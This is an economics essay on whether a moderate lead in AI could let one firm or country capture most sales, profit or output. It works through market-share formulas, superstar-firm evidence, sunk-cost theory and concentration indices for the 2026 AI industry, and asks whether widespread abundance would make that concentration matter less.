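# How a moderate lead in AI could concentrate economic gains, and what widespread abundance would change

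## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate an economy, giving one firm or country most of the sales, profit or output because its AI is better or cheaper than anyone else's. Writers on AI mostly associate this with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A less familiar version of the argument assumes only a moderate lead, where the leader's AI is better or cheaper by months of progress or tens of percent, and rivals could still match it. One answer to both versions is that AI will make goods so plentiful that it hardly matters who sells them.

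The argument concerns AI systems like those of late 2026 and their near successors, which fall short of superintelligence but can do a great deal. In late November 2026, four years after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put OpenAI and its rival Anthropic exactly level on model scores. He described models that help prove mathematical theorems and find software flaws faster than people can, and hundreds of millions of daily users, most of whom pay nothing.

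### Four premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Some actor, a firm or a state, holds a moderate lead in AI.
2. The lead wins that actor a share of sales or output out of proportion to the lead's size.
3. The lead lasts, or grows faster than rivals catch up.
4. Cheap, widely available goods do not dissolve the income that results.

All four premises have to hold. Suppose a company's model costs 20 percent less to run than the next best. If customers choose mainly by habit, the lower cost will attract few of them. If rivals match the price within a few months, the company gets one good year. And if everyone lives well regardless, its large income may not be much of a problem. If the premises hold, the likely result is winner-take-most, in which one actor gets most of the sales, profit or output while some rivals survive. This is weaker than winner-take-all, which leaves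 no significant rivals.

What the leader leads in also matters. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, divides the contest into compute (the chips in data centers), models, and applications. It estimates that, as of 2025, the United States has ten times China's compute, equivalent to one to two years of progress, or half to one model generation. According to the essay, China plans to tolerate that lag in models and win on applications such as factories, robots and drones. Both countries could therefore lead at the same time in different areas. A two-year gap is about the largest that could be called moderate. The gap between American and Chinese models may be much smaller. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months.

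### The better-known claim about superintelligence

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that until recently most discussion of AI assumed a "singleton", a single AI that ends up in control of the world, often after rapid self-improvement. On that view, AI is a winner-takes-all contest decided at one threshold.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, also from Astral Codex Ten, argues that a lead in AI would be decisive only if AI crosses the threshold where it starts improving itself without limit, which would make even a six-month lead unbridgeable overnight. Nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Ordinary AI is more like stealth bombers, because a country that is two years behind still has AI that is only slightly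 worse.

This is a persuasive account of power between states but a poorer guide to who earns the money. The essay notes that Edison, Benz and Ford got rich, and that world chip manufacturing is centered in Taiwan. As computers show, a technology can spread to nearly all its users while its supply stays concentrated, even without machines that improve themselves.

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), challenge the argument more directly in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, denying that a lead in AI wins or keeps a market. They argue that AI products have few network effects (a product has network effects when each new user makes it more valuable to the others) and that users increasingly treat models as interchangeable. Knowledge also spreads to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods,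 but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson consider whether self-improving AI could create a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to weaken this effect.

They also concede two exceptions, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips. Leaders in both fields have stayed ahead for decades because of heavy capital investment, industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. Neither case involved superintelligence. Whether an AI lead would last therefore depends largely on whether it comes from plants and know-how, as in lithography, or from having an idea first. Arbel and Tokson lean toward the second view. Spending in the industry is some evidence for the first. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9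 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). But rivals can also rent or build data centers, so large spending alone doesn't prove that a lead will last.

Some skeptics doubt even the threshold. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

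### Two kinds of decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other means that is large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Whether a lead is large enough depends on the rivals of the day. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Military force is the obvious way to gain such an advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores a peaceful way, in which the leading country's economy outgrows all the others.

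Sytsma (2026) uses the newer term *decisive economic advantage*, in a report of the same name for the research organization RAND, to describe a situation in which AI capability, the use of AI across the economy, and investment reinforce one another, so that an early lead widens. Eventually the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time to matter.

The second definition concerns whether a gap is growing or shrinking, regardless of its size. A country that is barely ahead but pulling away has a decisive economic advantage, while one that is far ahead but losing ground every year does not. A shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, states that the condition "is not the same as being ahead". The concept therefore suits an argument about moderate leads, although Sytsma's main model assumes that the lead, however modest, is in AI that can do any job a human can.

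### Sales, profit and output

"Dominating the economy" can mean having most of the sales, most of the profit or most of the world's output, and an actor can have one without the others.

Even sales can be measured in two ways, by units or by revenue. Apple shipped 20 percent of the world's smartphones in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in Reuters' *Apple leads global smartphone market with 20% share in 2025, says Counterpoint*. In the first quarter of 2026, it took 53 percent of the industry's wholesale revenue, according to TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Revenue, ASP, and Profit by Vendor by Price Tier* (2026). The periods differ, but most of the gap exists because Apple's phones are expensive.

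Revenue can also grow without producing a profit. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reported that sales and losses both rose in the same quarter. The commitments described above help explain how this can happen. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. At the end of October 2026, its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic may still do very well financially if revenue keeps climbing. For now, a large part of what customers pay for AI goes to the suppliers of computing power.

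Including the roughly $70 billion run rate that Parekh gives for OpenAI, the two leading labs together sell about $150 billion a year. That equals less than 0.2% of world output, which is well over $100 trillion. Even this overstates their share, because output statistics count only the value a firm adds to what it buys from others. The labs attract attention because of their growth. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculated that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

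For a country the starting point is quite different, since the United States already produces about a quarter of world output. But a country's share of output can also differ from its companies' share of profits. Forethought imagines American AI directing German workers in German factories. The American companies make the AI sales, but the factories' output counts as German. Who gets the profit depends on competition. A single AI supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain, while several competing suppliers might leave most of it with the factory owners. Anyone who claims that a winner takes "most" therefore has to specify whether that means output, sales or profit.

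### Rent, log gaps and elasticities

Three pieces of economic vocabulary recur in the argument.

In economics, *rent* is income above what is needed to keep a person, a resource or a firm in its present use. David Henderson, in an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, gives the example of someone who earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for anything over $130,000. The other $20,000 is rent. An AI company's rent is any profit beyond the return that investors require to keep their money in the business. A company can have enormous sales and no rent if competition pushes its prices down to its costs.

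The *log gap* measures how far apart two parties are in proportion. It is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's:

log gap = ln(leader ÷ follower)

If two neighbors earn $60,000 and $30,000, the ratio of their incomes is 2, and the log gap, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 0.69. Equal incomes would give a log gap of 0. A 5 percent raise for both increases the difference in dollars from $30,000 to $31,500, but the log gap stays at 0.69 because the ratio is unchanged. The log gap is therefore a good test of whether a lead is really widening. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If the richer neighbor works a third more hours at one and a half times the hourly pay, the two advantages contribute 0.29 and 0.41, which add up (with rounding) to 0.69. Sytsma uses log gaps to compare the incomes of rival blocs. He classes dominance as extreme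 at a hundredfold difference, which is a log gap of 4.6.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. It is the percentage change in the ratio of quantities bought for each one percent change in the ratio of prices. It appears in two places in the argument, with a different symbol for each.

The elasticity of substitution between rival suppliers of the same thing is written σ (sigma). If one of two gas stations on opposite corners raises its price by 1 percent and its sales fall by 8 percent relative to the other's, σ is 8. The higher σ is, the more business a supplier can win with a small advantage in price or quality.

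The elasticity of substitution between different kinds of goods is written ε (epsilon). If televisions become 1 percent cheaper relative to haircuts and people buy only half a percent more televisions per haircut, ε is 0.5. When ε is below 1, the share of spending on the good that became cheaper falls, and the share on other goods rises. When ε is above 1, spending shifts toward the good that became cheaper. σ can be high even when ε is low. For example, a driver may cross the road to save a few cents on gas but have no use for more than one tank of it.

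### Three senses of abundance

The word "abundance" covers at least three different situations.

The narrowest form of abundance is cheap AI services, where a legal draft or a piece of software that once took a professional a week costs a few dollars or nothing. This has already happened to some extent, since many people use AI for free.

In a broader sense, abundance means cheap goods in general, including food, clothes, energy and medical care as well as software. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) gives the standard account of how this happens, in which higher productivity lowers prices, raises wages and gives people more purchasing power and leisure.

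The third sense is widespread abundance, where most goods are cheap and nearly everyone can afford them. Low prices don't guarantee this, because what a household can buy also depends on its income. If prices fall by 80 percent, a household whose income falls by half can buy two and a half times as much as before, but one whose income falls by 90 percent can buy only half as much. In the standard account, wages rise as prices fall, but AI that replaces workers could prevent wages from rising.

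ITIF, a Washington think tank, is more hopeful about who gains. Its *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (2026) argues that automating half of all high-wage jobs would reduce inequality, because middle and lower earners would pay less for lawyers, consultants and psychiatrists, and fewer people would earn those large salaries. But it attributes income inequality chiefly to winner-take-all rewards at the very top, such as those of sports stars and hedge fund managers, and doesn't expect AI to remove them, so services could become cheaper for many people while a few still earn extreme incomes.

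The fourth premise therefore refers to abundance in the widespread sense. Cheap AI services don't undermine the argument, since the leader may win its customers through low prices. Cheap goods in general don't undermine it either if the income from making them goes to a small group and others have little to spend. It becomes plausible that the leader's share no longer affects anyone else's standard of living only when nearly everyone can afford a good life.

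Even then, ownership could remain unequal. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, considers a future so rich that slight redistribution and private charity let the poor "live like kings", while a few immortal trillionaires control most of the resources in reach. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* is less worried, and suggests that there would be too much surplus for dividing it to feel urgent. But that suggestion is about the world after a technological singularity, when AI has packed thousands of years of progress into a few. The argument from a moderate lead assumes far less powerful AI, so anyone using the suggestion against it would need a separate reason to expect the same plenty.

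## How a small advantage becomes a large market share

A moderate lead in AI brings economic power only if buyers respond strongly to it. If AI services were identical and switching cost nothing, a supplier that charged 1 percent less than its rivals would win every customer. Buyers in most real markets respond less strongly, and economists use a simple formula to calculate the leader's share of sales from the size of its lead and σ, the elasticity of substitution between rival suppliers.

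### The share formula

Suppose two companies sell the same kind of AI service and one of them becomes cheaper. By the definition of σ, each 1 percent fall in its relative price raises the relative quantity it sells by about σ percent. If σ is the same at every price, then:

quantity ratio = (rival's price ÷ leader's price)^σ

Sales in dollars are quantity times price. The leader sells more units but gets less for each one, which takes 1 off the exponent:

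sales ratio = (rival's price ÷ leader's price)^(σ − 1)

Higher quality works like a lower price. To a buyer who wants finished tasks, a model that completes 20 percent more of them for the same money is simply cheaper per task. So the general version compares quality per dollar:

leader's sales ÷ rival's sales = (leader's quality per dollar ÷ rival's quality per dollar)^(σ − 1)

The argument also assumes that both firms charge the same *markup*, which is price divided by the cost of supplying one more unit. If technology lets one firm deliver 20 percent more per dollar of cost, its buyers then get 20 percent more per dollar they spend.

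With a 20 percent lead and σ = 4, the leader sells 1.2³, or $1.73, for every dollar its rival sells. That is 63 percent of the market. Other values of σ give very different results, as do more rivals:

| σ | Leader's sales for each $1 a rival sells | Leader's share against one rival | Leader's share against four equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.10 | 52% | 21% |
| 4 | $1.73 | 63% | 30% |
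| 10 | $5.16 | 84% | 56% |

Five equal firms would each have 20 percent of sales. At σ = 10, a 20 percent lead nearly triples one firm's share, giving it most of the market's sales, and cuts each of the others to about 11 percent.

The log gap between two firms' sales is σ − 1 times the log gap between their quality per dollar. To outsell a single rival two to one, a firm needs to offer four times the rival's quality per dollar when σ is 1.5, but only 26 percent more when σ is 4 and 8 percent more when σ is 10.

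The interchangeable models that Arbel and Tokson describe have a high σ, so a small lead should win more sales while it lasts. The leader should also lose those sales more easily. If the rival moves 20 percent ahead instead, the shares in the table swap.

### Superstars

The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the classic account of such markets in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). He identified two conditions under which slightly more talented performers can earn vastly more than others. First, audiences must find lesser talent a poor substitute for greater talent, so that several mediocre concerts don't add up to one brilliant one. Second, a performer must be able to serve a large audience with about as much effort as a small one.

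Suppose two singers perform in halls with 1,000 seats. Listeners will pay $22 to hear the better one and $20 to hear the other, so the better singer earns 10 percent more a night. Then both start selling recordings at the same price. Most listeners buy the better singer's, so that singer can now earn ten times as much as the other or more, though neither voice has changed. Other singers lose work because the best one can now reach their audiences.

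AI meets the second condition well, since a developer can run the same model for one customer or for millions, given enough computers. It meets the first only for some work. Ten failed attempts to find a security flaw are no substitute for one success, but a slightly weaker model is usually good enough to summarize a meeting.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, point out that human expertise is in fixed supply, so the people who have it can earn rent. Firms can copy an AI's expertise for the price of the computing power, which removes that scarcity. The owner of the best model can still earn rent by charging for access, but only as long as nobody else offers an equal model.

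### Superstar firms

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) applies the superstar idea to companies to explain why workers' share of national income has fallen in many countries. In the paper's theory, when something like global competition or easier comparison shopping online makes buyers more sensitive to price and quality, sales shift toward the most productive firms. These firms have high markups and spend a smaller share of their income on wages, so labor's share of national income can fall even if it stays the same inside every firm.

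To test this, Autor and colleagues used the U.S. Economic Census, which records sales and payrolls every five years. The data cover 676 industries from 1982 to 2012, in six sectors that make up about 80 percent of employment and output. For each industry, they calculated the share of sales that went to the four largest firms and to the twenty largest.

Sales became more concentrated in all six sectors. In retail, the top four firms' share of sales in an average industry grew by 2.3 percentage points every five years, and in manufacturing by 1.0. Employment became less concentrated than sales, so the leaders were selling more without hiring in proportion. Labor's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, an extra 10-point rise in the top twenty firms' share of sales went with an extra fall of about 2.3 points in payroll's share of value added (sales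 minus the cost of materials and other purchases).

Payroll's share of value added in manufacturing fell by 16 points over the thirty years. About 13 of those points came from business moving from surviving firms that spent more of their income on wages to those that spent less. The average surviving firm's own labor share fell by only 3 points, and the effects of new and closing firms canceled out. Autor and colleagues give a rough estimate, which they call highly speculative, that rising concentration explains about half of the fall in labor's share of sales outside finance, but only about a tenth of it in manufacturing.

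The argument about AI depends on the superstars' advantages having been small, and the study supports that only indirectly. Productivity growth was slow for much of the period, which is odd if the best firms were taking over. One possible explanation, according to Autor and colleagues, is that the leaders were only modestly more productive, so a large shift in sales did little for the economy as a whole. Another is that the leaders' know-how was spreading more slowly to other firms. They don't settle which is right.

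Other economists, including Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, blame weaker enforcement of competition law in the United States. On this view, big firms grew because they were allowed to limit competition, and their size is little evidence of how good they are. Autor and colleagues reply that concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators have been stricter. They add that the industries that became more concentrated had faster growth in patents and productivity, and that their prices did not systematically rise. Weaker competition should also have raised markups at most firms, but the typical manufacturer's markup barely moved. The average weighted by firm size did rise, from about 1.2 to 1.8 on one measure, as business moved to firms with high markups.

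These are good reasons to doubt that market power explains everything, but they don't rule it out. The two camps disagree about whether European concentration rose because they use different databases. When Autor and colleagues broke down the fall in labor's share by another method, they found that the share had also fallen within the largest firms, as one would expect if those firms were using their size to charge more. A company can also win its position by being better and then defend it by other means. Of the 500 largest publicly traded American companies in 2015, 82 percent had been in the top 500 five years earlier. The equivalent figure for 2000 was 66 percent.

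### Firms that use AI

All of this evidence predates modern AI. If AI is now creating superstar firms in ordinary industries, the firms that use it well should be pulling ahead of their competitors. So far, studies from 2026 show that leading firms are adopting AI sooner, but not that AI has increased their lead.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched customer records for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, with the financial accounts of American public companies. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top 5 percent of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest. Firms with high revenue per employee were also more likely to adopt.

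But the study measured size and revenue before the companies adopted the product, so these differences can't be results of using it. Larger adopters also used it less per employee than smaller ones did. And the comparison isn't a clean one between users and non-users of AI, since some of the "non-adopters" may be customers of OpenAI's competitors. (All of the study's authors work for OpenAI or were paid contractors.)

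*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) looked at the results more directly. The researchers used a language model to grade large American companies from 1 (no use) to 5 (AI built deeply into the business), based on what the companies wrote about AI in their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. In 2025, 11 percent got a 5. Among technology firms, the average net profit margin was 14.4 percent at grade 1, 12.4 percent at grade 3 and 17.4 percent at grade 5. This "J-curve" is consistent with companies first paying to reorganize their work around AI and benefiting only later.

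The same pattern would also appear if very profitable companies happened to be the keenest on AI. Two-thirds of the companies that scored 4 or 5 in 2025 were technology firms, and some of them sell AI as well as use it. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI use and revenue per employee, where a productivity advantage should appear. Apple's position suggests that a company can dominate its market without being good at AI. It is the only member of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of giant American technology companies, that has not scored 5 in every year since 2023, yet it takes about half of the smartphone industry's revenue.

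Hiring may show concentration earlier than sales do, because companies hire people before they sell what those people make. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (a 2026 study of job moves) reports that the top firms are taking a growing share of the AI specialists who change employers. If these specialists produce better AI or better uses of it, the top firms' share of sales could grow too. Confirming that would take several more years of company accounts.

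### Why a large share can bring a small profit

Suppose a unit of AI service costs the leader $80 to supply and its only rival $100. The services are identical, so buyers choose the cheaper one. The leader sets its price just under $100 and gets the whole market, because the rival would lose money on every sale at that price. Economists call this *limit pricing*. Even with the whole market, the leader can't earn more than $20 a unit, because a higher price would bring the rival back.

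Now the rival cuts its cost to $85, so the leader has to charge just under $85. The leader still makes every sale, so its market share doesn't change, but its profit drops from $20 a unit to $5. On a million units a year, that leaves $5 million instead of $20 million to cover the fixed cost of building its models. To get back to $20 a unit, the leader would have to cut its own cost to $65.

The share formula contains a similar trade-off, because buyers who switch easily give the leader more of the sales but less profit on each dollar. Autor and colleagues note that when σ is constant and there are many sellers, they all charge the same markup. That markup, σ ÷ (σ − 1), leaves 1/σ of each firm's revenue as profit before fixed costs, which is 25 percent when σ is 4 and 10 percent when σ is 10.

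A leader can also choose to give up some share for a higher markup. Once it has most of the market, a low price wins it few new customers, so it does better by charging a higher markup than its rival. The leader's shares in the table are therefore too high for a market with only two sellers. If both firms set their most profitable prices and buyers spend a fixed total, a 20 percent cost advantage gives the leader about 65 percent of sales at σ = 10, compared with 84 percent under the formula. At σ = 4, it gets 56 percent instead of 63. The leader at σ = 10 keeps about 24 percent of its revenue before fixed costs, while its rival keeps about 15 percent. Larger manufacturers in the census data have higher markups, so real firms seem to behave in roughly this way.

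### What weakens the formula

Weak firms survive productivity gaps much larger than 20 percent. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, cites economist Chad Syverson's estimate that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, producers at the 90th percentile of productivity were 1.92 times as productive as those at the 10th. The less productive ones were more likely to close, but many were still in business.

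Varied tastes are one reason, because the leader's advantage differs from buyer to buyer. A model that is 20 percent better on average may be 40 percent better at programming and no better at drafting contracts, in which case it will win over programmers but not lawyers. The more buyers disagree about which product is best, the lower σ is for the market as a whole.

The formula also assumes that the leader can serve everyone who wants to buy. An AI company with enough chips to meet 40 percent of demand can't sell more than that, however good its model is. It can raise its price until demand falls to match its capacity, so a chip shortage may limit its market share but still leave it very profitable.

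The difficulty of coordinating people may limit how large firms that use AI can grow. In the model by Imas and colleagues, output per worker first rises as a firm grows, because people can specialize, and then falls as coordinating them gets harder. In one example, six programmers working together produce 5.0 units each, while twelve in a single firm produce only 4.8 each. Making all of them more competent raises output, but the best size for the firm is still six. Better AI could even shrink firms, since a few managers could do more with AI agents.

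Large firms come to dominate in this model only if AI also gets much better at coordination. Past a certain threshold, adding agents keeps raising output per agent, and the market shifts suddenly toward a few very large firms. Imas and colleagues consider today's AI models fairly poor at coordinating. Their results depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show that a firm can lead in AI ability without becoming larger than its rivals.

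Many buyers also divide their spending among suppliers. A company might send difficult problems to the best model and routine ones to the cheapest. It might keep a second supplier in case the first has an outage or raises its prices. Such a buyer will keep paying the weaker supplier something even when the leader is ahead on every test.

Finally, switching costs slow changes in market share. Moving to another AI supplier can mean rewriting software, retraining staff and waiting for a contract to end. Suppose two firms each start with half the market, one moves 20 percent ahead, and only a fifth of customers reconsider their choice in a given year. Even if 84 percent of those customers pick the leader, its share after one year is about 57 percent. A lead that lasts only a few months would gain it even less. Switching costs also help a company that already has most of the customers, which can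 keep many of them for years after a rival has overtaken it.

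## Why few firms may supply the best AI models

The leader's share depends heavily on the number of rivals, which the share formula takes as given. The number of firms that can stay near the front of AI depends on how much a competitive model costs to build and whether that cost rises as the market grows.

### A large cost before the first sale

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines the market for foundation models, which are large general models that firms adapt to particular uses. Training such a model is a large one-time expense. Adapting it to a field such as medicine costs much less, and running it for one more customer costs very little. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from its GPT-4o model, which was close to the estimated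 cost of running it.

A developer has to recover the training cost from the margin on later use. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, gives the condition for training a model at all:

profit per unit of use × total expected use ≥ training cost

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns 10 cents more per task than it costs to run. It breaks even at 10 billion tasks. If customers need 15 billion tasks over the model's life, one supplier makes a $500 million profit, but two suppliers with half the market each lose $250 million. Both can break even only if demand reaches 20 billion tasks or the margin rises.

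The same model can edit text, find errors in code and answer questions about health, so customers in many industries help pay for one training run. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, estimates that a 10 percent rise in training cost goes with only about a 4 percent rise in price, because suppliers spread the cost over more users, which a small supplier is less able to do.

Newcomers also have trouble getting chips, data and skilled people. Korinek and Vipra expected chips to remain a bottleneck for years. They cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites block the programs OpenAI uses to collect text, so new firms can't freely gather the text that earlier developers could. Experts prefer employers that have plenty of computing power, and new firms often have to pay them extra to leave a leading lab. Developers can increasingly make up for a shortage of data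 by training models on text that other models have written, but this requires more computing power.

### How the market could tip

Korinek and Vipra worry most that the market will *tip*, as several online platform markets did after the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years. Most then gave up, and one or a few survivors earned monopoly profits. Economies of scale, network effects, user data, and customers' reluctance to switch all contributed.

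Foundation models have similar economies of scale, and their users may be just as slow to switch. The other two forces are weaker, since AI products have few network effects and a model's quality doesn't come mainly from user data. Korinek and Vipra add that a lab can use its best model to help build the next one, an advantage the platforms lacked.

The cost of a leading model has also risen much faster than the cost of an online platform did. Spending on computing power for the largest models had grown about threefold a year for fifteen years, and at that rate a market of constant size would support fewer and fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether it would grow faster than costs. In 2026 revenue has grown faster than costs did under the old trend, with OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rising 3.5-fold in eight months.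 That leaves room for more firms unless developers respond to the larger market by spending more.

### Competition so far

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), the first draft of the same study, described a "tendency towards natural monopoly". A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. OpenAI and Microsoft, which resold OpenAI's models, together took 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023.

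The revised version describes fierce competition. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and anyone could download several of them for free. On a popular website where users compare two anonymous answers, OpenAI's best model was expected to beat Google's second-ranked model only 55 percent of the time and the fourth-ranked model 58 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place 17 months after its founding. All four leading labs had released or updated their top model within the previous three months.

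Prices also fell quickly. In less than 20 months, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent while improving the model. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to *Bertrand competition*, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Meta went further and gave its Llama models away, which took little from its revenue because it earns its money from advertising. Any firm charging for a model of similar quality had to compete with a free one.

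But a price war doesn't show that the market will keep many suppliers, because prices that only cover running costs leave nothing to pay for training. Symeonidis (1999), in *Price Competition and Market Structure*, studied a case where a law made competition tougher. In the 1950s, agreements among producers restricted competition in nearly half of British manufacturing. A 1956 law led firms to abandon most of them from 1959 on. Symeonidis followed the affected industries until 1977 and compared them with industries that had never had such agreements.

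Where price competition intensified, the five largest firms' share of the market rose by about 6 percentage points, as weaker firms closed or merged. The effect was no smaller in industries that spent heavily on research or advertising. Margins had fallen too low to cover fixed costs, and they recovered only when fewer firms remained. AI suppliers can delay this consolidation if investors keep funding their losses, but some smaller developers have already stopped competing. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with other startups.

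### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

In most markets, growth makes room for new sellers. In a standard model, N equal firms each decide how much to produce, and buyers spend a fixed total on their products. Each firm's profit before fixed costs is the market's total sales divided by N². If annual sales are $100 billion and each firm has annual fixed costs of $1 billion, ten firms can break even. If sales grow to $400 billion, twenty can.

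In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why this fails in some industries. A *sunk cost* is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. Sutton called the cost *exogenous* when technology determines it, as with the price of the smallest efficient factory. It is *endogenous* when firms choose how much to spend to improve or promote their products, as with research and advertising.

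The reward for this second kind of spending grows with the market. An improvement that wins 2 percent of sales is worth $2 billion in a market of $100 billion and $8 billion in a market of $400 billion, so firms in the larger market will pay more for it. Their rivals have to match them or fall behind. If the market quadruples and each firm's fixed costs rise from $1 billion to $4 billion, the market can still support only ten firms. If fixed costs rise to $16 billion instead, it can support five.

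Symeonidis found this pattern in the British data. Among industries with mostly exogenous costs, those with larger markets were less concentrated, but this was not true among industries that spent heavily on advertising or research.

Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, found a limit on the number of firms that doesn't depend on fixed costs. In their model, products differ only in quality, each buyer takes one unit or none, and richer buyers will pay more for quality. The limit exists if better products cost so little more to supply that every buyer would choose the best one if all firms sold at cost. Competition among firms with better products then pushes their prices so low that nobody wants the worst products, even at cost.

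The limit on the number of firms is easiest to calculate when serving a customer costs nothing and incomes are evenly spread. Under Shaked and Sutton's equations, the best firm serves at least everyone with more than half of the highest income. The second firm's customers reach down to a quarter of the highest income or lower, and the third firm's to an eighth or lower. If the richest buyer earns eight times as much as the poorest, three firms serve the whole market, leaving no customers for a fourth. Having ten times as many buyers would increase the three firms' earnings but still leave no customers for a fourth firm.

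### Whether frontier AI fits the theory

Sutton's mechanism requires that higher spending improve quality. Korinek and Vipra point to *scaling laws*, measured patterns in how models improve with more training compute, and xAI shows that a newcomer with enough money can rise quickly. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that breakthroughs come from many independent experiments, and that greater scale mostly refines what already works. If so, a small firm with a new idea could overtake a large one. The leading developers are still investing heavily in scale, as Anthropic's purchase commitments show, although much of that money will pay for running models as well as building them.

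How many firms share a market also depends on whether quality comes from fixed costs or from the cost of each unit. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) compared restaurants and daily newspapers across American cities. A better meal takes better ingredients and more labor every time a restaurant serves it. In larger cities, restaurants offered a wider range of quality, and each kept a small share of the market. A newspaper's reporting costs the same however many copies it prints. Larger cities had better newspapers, but their markets did not split among more papers.

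Training a model costs the same whether it serves one user or a million. But a model can also give a better answer by reasoning for longer, which uses more computing power for every question. The more quality depends on long reasoning, the less Shaked and Sutton's limit on the number of firms applies.

Their assumption that everyone agrees on which product is best fits AI poorly, because buyers' needs differ. The limit on the number of firms may also be high, because some buyers of AI will pay very little for quality while others, such as banks, will pay a great deal. If the buyer who cares most about quality values it a thousand times as much as the buyer who cares least, the calculation above allows up to ten firms.

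Sutton's later work, however, suggests that general-purpose models would favor concentration. According to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000), a review of his second book on the subject, concentration depends on how much a firm can gain from its research spending, which he called alpha. Drug companies spend heavily on research, but Sutton classed their industry as low-alpha. Industrial flow meters use up to nine technologies, and leading in one doesn't give a firm the lead in the others. AI would resemble flow meters if programming, drug design and robotics each needed a separate kind of model. If one general model is best at all of them, its maker can win many markets with a single research budget.

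The theory therefore fits difficult work, where buyers will pay for the strongest model, much better than routine work. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, predicts that the markets for the two will separate. In its scenario for 2030, a single frontier training run costs $18 billion to $38 billion, while matching earlier frontier models by building on free ones costs about $5 million. Like luxury cars, the best models would then be profitable but sold to a minority of buyers.

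These figures depend on uncertain growth rates. Korinek and Vipra thought simple extrapolation pointed to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, though tripling Gemini Ultra's cost every year until 2030 gives only about $300 billion. At either cost, few firms could afford to compete for the luxury segment.

### The market in 2026

The usual measure of market concentration is the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equally sized firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities treat a market with a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

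Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the industry's supply chain, applied this index to each layer:

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use on one platform | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
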